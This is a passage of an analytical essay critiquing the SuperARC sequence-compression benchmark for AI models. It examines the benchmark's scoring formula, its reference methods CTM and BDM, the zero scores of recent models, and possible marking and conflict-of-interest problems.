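| ChatGPT-4.5 | 100 ordinal | 1.00 × 0.419 / 10 | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.7 | 81 ordinal, 19 incorrect | 0.81 × 0.407 / 10 | 0.033 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6 in the top class, 14 ordinal, 80 incorrect | 0.06 × 0.449 + 0.14 × 0.428 / 10 | 0.033 |
| Gemini (version not given) | 100 print | 1.00 × 0.762 / 100 | 0.008 |
| GPT-5, ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 | 100 incorrect | 0 | 0.000 |

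Claude 3.5 ties with Claude 3.7 despite getting about four times as many answers wrong, because one answer in the top class counts about as much as ten ordinal answers. The top row of the designers' own table lists AIXI, CTM and BDM together, with a score of 1.000.

### What the designers concluded

Fifteen of the 28 models got every answer wrong, including all the newest, from late 2025. Six others, among them GPT-4o mini and early versions of DeepSeek and Qwen, copied out all 100 sequences. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that recent models have become worse at abstraction while improving on tests designed around people. They make an exception for Grok, although Grok-3 scored 0.001 and its two successors 0.000. Meta's was the only family whose score rose, from 0.000 to 0.004.

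In one of several other experiments, the designers asked ChatGPT to write programs in seven languages to produce integer sequences of increasing complexity. Most of the correct programs simply printed the sequence. The Mathematica programs were a partial exception, and they compressed sequences of medium complexity better than simple ones. The designers attribute this to Mathematica's built-in functions for many well-known sequences. This is another case where the choice of reference machine affects the result.

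Another experiment tested three time-series forecasting models on predicting the last digit of binary sequences, some random and some with a simple structure. On the structured sequences, Lag-Llama was right 70 per cent of the time, while TimeGPT-1 and Chronos barely reached 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. On the random sequences, all three did about equally badly, as expected of any method.

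Language models did much better on SuperARC-seq when the designers added 90 integer sequences, with more answers falling into the top two classes. The designers attribute this to memory, because a model trained on many examples of the Fibonacci numbers can match them to a formula without working out the rule. They therefore score only the binary sequences, which are less likely to appear in training data.

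Memory probably explains part of the difference, but integers also give a solver more evidence. Ten binary digits carry at most ten bits, and many rules fit them. Ten large integers can carry hundreds of bits and rule out nearly every wrong formula. An examiner could separate the two explanations by using integer sequences from newly invented rules, which no model can have memorised. Leaving out the integers removes the memorised items, but also the items where a model could best show that it had found a rule.

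Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues accept that a system could excel at SuperARC "while completely lacking social intelligence, embodied reasoning, common sense, or goal-directed behaviour". They consider abstraction and prediction the parts of intelligence that matter most for building scientific theories. They report no human scores on the test and don't necessarily expect people to do well.

SuperARC's developers see resistance to leaked answers as one of its advantages over ARC, whose fixed puzzles they suspect have leaked. But ARC Prize keeps its private puzzles away from third parties, while the SuperARC sequences were published in the article's supplement. Future models may therefore train on them, though an examiner can easily generate new ones.

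### When copying is the best answer

The low weight for printing assumes that every sequence has a rule to find, but many short sequences have none. Patterned strings are rare, and for a string of 20 or 30 digits, stating a rule can easily take more space than the digits themselves. The designers sort their binary sequences into random and structured ones. For a random sequence, printing it in full is close to the shortest possible description.

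Even when a sequence has an obvious rule, a program that copies it may be shorter than one that uses the rule. *A Simple Question To Quell "AGI" Hysterics*, a forum post, gives a string of 160 binary digits and a line of Python that prints it. The string consists of the numbers 0 to 31, each written with five binary digits. The line has 55 characters, compared with 169 for a command that contains the whole string, so using the rule saves two-thirds of the length. But if the string stops after the first four numbers, the copying command has 29 characters and the rule-based line still has 54. The rule-based line doesn't become shorter until the string reaches 50 digits.

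A much shorter program can produce those 20 digits without using a rule. The digits equal 1,091 when read as a binary number, and a 21-character command can convert 1,091 to binary and pad it with zeros. The same method works for any binary string, even a random one. Under the published definitions, such an answer is correct and counts as neither printing the sequence nor listing the positions of its 1s, so it seems to belong in the top class. A model could therefore earn the full weight on every item without finding any pattern.

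Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues kept their prompts as simple as possible so as not to help the models. For the code experiment, the prompt asked only for code that produces the sequence, without explanations or comments, so it may not have been clear that the examiners wanted a short program. A command that prints the sequence does exactly what this prompt asks and is hard to get wrong. A competent programmer might well give the same answer. The designers treat printing the sequence as equivalent to not understanding it, which would be a fairer inference if they had asked for the shortest program.

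### A compression factor that ignores length

Compression reduces length, so the factor δ should show whether a formula is shorter than its sequence. It doesn't, because rescaling BDM removes the effect of size. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues chose the rescaled version because complexity estimates are unreliable for short strings and because rescaling allows comparisons between strings of different lengths.

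Suppose a sequence of 1,000 bits has a rescaled complexity of 0.3, and three answers all reproduce it. The numbers are made up.

| Answer | Length | Rescaled complexity | Ratio | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short program without repetition | 100 bits | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Copy of the sequence | 1,000 bits | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Long program full of repetition | 5,000 bits | 0.2 | 1.50 | 0.91 |

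The program that compresses the sequence to a tenth of its length gets the lowest factor, and the one that makes it five times as long gets the highest. This problem is general because the shortest program for a sequence can't contain much repetition, or a still shorter program would exist. Its rescaled complexity will therefore usually be high.

The factor also depends on properties of the sequence that are unrelated to the answer. A sequence of zeros has a rescaled complexity of 0, so the ratio is 0 for any formula with a complexity above 0, however short. Because a class factor is a harmonic mean, one such item would reduce the factor for the whole class to 0.

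By the designers' criterion, a model has compressed a sequence only if the ratio is above 1, which means a δ above 0.762. No class average in their table is above that. ChatGPT-4.5's δ of 0.419 corresponds to a ratio of about 0.45, so its formulas were, in relative terms, more than twice as complex as the sequences. It finished first because an ordinal answer, which lists the positions of the 1s, has ten times the weight of an answer that prints the sequence. But when half the digits are 1s, the list is normally longer than the sequence, and it shows no more understanding than printing the sequence does.

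The score doesn't measure prediction directly either. The examiners run each formula and check its output against the digits they already showed the model. Withholding the last few digits would have tested prediction, as the time-series experiment did.

### The perfect score of the reference method

The designers write that CTM and BDM "would achieve perfect scores in all categories". They base this on how the methods work, not on marking the methods' answers as they marked the language models'. AIXI, which shares the row, can't run on any computer. No answer can earn a δ of exactly 1, because tanh is always below 1, and the ratio would have to be above 4 for δ to round to 1.000.

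CTM would probably not do so well under the same rules. For each block, it returns a small Turing machine that prints the block. A machine with two symbols and five states has ten instructions, each with 22 possible forms, so there are 22¹⁰ such machines, or about 27 trillion. Specifying one of them takes about 45 bits, while writing out a 12-bit block takes only 12, so CTM's program is longer than the block it prints. BDM then has to join these programs in the right order, and its formula doesn't count the bits needed to specify that order.

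Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also claim that algorithmic information theory can accurately predict a sequence, rather than guess it, "regardless of the string's complexity". This can't be true of random digits, because nobody can correctly predict more than half of a fair coin's flips on average. Zenil's own definition of superintelligence requires predictions only where they are possible.

The time-series comparison also depends on the reference method. The examiners chose the structured sequences for having patterns that BDM recognises, meaning that BDM assigns them an unusually low complexity for their length. In SuperARC-seq, BDM also rates the formulas.

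The designers give three reasons for trusting BDM. The models failed mostly on short sequences, where BDM is most accurate. The failures covered a wide range of complexity and did not depend on small differences. And the reference method searches systematically for actual programs instead of relying on BDM's estimates. The first two reasons are sound for the scores of zero, because an incorrect answer scores 0 whatever its complexity. The third allows an easy check. If the search produced a program for each of the 100 sequences, the designers could calculate φ for those programs and publish it alongside the language models' scores.

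All four designers list the company Oxford Immune Algorithmics as an affiliation. Zenil founded it, and King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes it as leading the application of superintelligence to healthcare. The SuperARC article declares no competing interests. But the designers developed the method they rank first and have described its applications in earlier work, so independent scoring would make the comparison more convincing.

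The top row also raises a question of validity. CTM and BDM already run on ordinary computers. If they represent superintelligence, then a table of short programs combined with a statistical formula has reached it, with none of the consequences that Good expected from an ultraintelligent machine. The designers reply that BDM is more than a lookup table because it combines the programs according to the laws of information theory. That describes the method fairly, but combining programs this way doesn't enable BDM to design a better machine.

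### Fifteen models without a correct answer

The zeros are the most striking result and the hardest to interpret. Copying a short sequence counts as correct, and language models can do this easily. A model that was right only 5 per cent of the time would have about a 1 in 170 chance of getting all 100 wrong. Either the newest models almost never answered by copying, or their answers failed for some other reason.

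They may have looked for a rule each time, as the request for a formula suggests, and not found one that worked. In that case, trying would have lowered their scores, because a model that always copies gets 0.008, while one that always tries to find a rule and fails gets 0. This would still be a failure, since a careful solver checks a formula against the digits before answering. But it would not show that the copying models were better at abstraction, because they never attempted any.

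Another possibility is a mismatch between the answers and the marking. If a model counts positions from 0 and the examiner counts from 1, every ordinal answer is off by one and fails. Answers could also fail because they use an unfamiliar notation or include a sentence of explanation that the marking program can't read. The article contains no direct evidence for this, but the results fit a systematic cause. For 22 of the 28 models, all 100 answers fell into a single class. GPT-4o got everything wrong, while the smaller GPT-4o mini copied everything correctly.

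GPT-4o's score of zero on SuperARC is particularly odd because Yoran and colleagues had found that it could often reproduce 128-byte pieces of speech by writing the data into a program. It could presumably copy a short string of 0s and 1s the same way, so the zero probably reflects what the examiners asked for or accepted.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues tested how stable the scores were by drawing random samples of 25 to 100 sequences, with repeats, and recalculating φ. The scores hardly changed, which is good evidence that they don't depend on a few unusual sequences. But this test can't detect mistakes in the marking. If all of a model's answers are marked incorrect, every sample will give a score of 0, even if the marking is wrong.

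The test conditions also matter. The designers say the models used standard decoding with a limited context, but they don't report in the article how much reasoning each model used or whether it could run code. A model that can run its own formula can compare the output with the sequence and correct a mistake. Some rows also give only a company or family name, such as Meta, Mistral or Qwen, which makes it difficult to tell how much newer one entry is than another.

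### Why other measures rose

The ranking puts GPT-4o mini above GPT-5, which conflicts with other evidence. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising over the same period. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 specialist questions, also rose. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), OpenAI's o1 had the best score when the exam was launched in January 2025, at 8.3 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4 per cent by February 2026.

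Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues argue that a model can improve on such tests by learning more of what people have written, and they expect the scores to come close to measuring only memorisation. They think SuperARC must measure something different, and arguably more fundamental, because its scores have moved in the opposite direction. The exam fits this account fairly well, since many of its questions require specialised knowledge. Its designers also removed every question that the models of the time could answer, which kept the first scores low.

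Memorisation is a poorer explanation for models' gains on long software tasks and on ARC-AGI-3's private games, whose rules a player has to discover. Opposite trends on two tests show only that the tests don't measure the same thing. SuperARC's scores would also fall if newer models had become less willing to copy a sequence when asked for a formula. To establish that SuperARC measures a more fundamental ability, its designers would need to show that its scores predict success at something else, such as finding laws in scientific data. They don't report any such evidence, whereas Huang and colleagues found a strong correlation between how well models compress text and their benchmark scores.

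Two outside experts commented favourably on the preprint in King's College London's announcement. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, wrote that the results fit his view that such models are not moving towards real intelligence. Mark Bishop, an emeritus professor of cognitive computing, found the case for their limitations compelling and thought BDM deserved further study. Both wrote in April 2025, before most of the models that scored 0 existed.

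Zenil's position in 2026 is less dismissive than the table suggests. He told Nautilus that the deep-learning school, which expects general intelligence to come from more data and pattern matching, was "more right than I believed at the beginning". He also acknowledged that AI systems had recently found creative solutions to mathematical problems that had been open for decades. He said the systems succeeded because they are no longer pure language models, since developers have connected them to symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules.

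This explanation is plausible but hard to reconcile with the zeros. If ChatGPT-5.2 already combines a language model with symbolic tools, then either the examiners tested it without those tools, and the score doesn't describe the system people use, or it failed even with them. Failure with the tools would count against the article's conclusion that further progress requires symbolic methods.

In any case, that conclusion goes beyond the mathematics. The article relies on a proof that prediction and compression are equivalent, but arithmetic coding shows that this holds for any predictor, whether it is a neural network, a set of rules or both. The equivalence therefore can't show which kind developers should build.

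A new run of the test could easily settle much of this, since the designers have published their data and code and plan to add new models to the table. The examiners could ask explicitly for the shortest program, count its bits, withhold some digits to check the program's predictions, and mark the output of CTM and BDM in the same way. They could also ask each model to copy the 100 sequences. If GPT-5 failed at that too, the marking would almost certainly be at fault.
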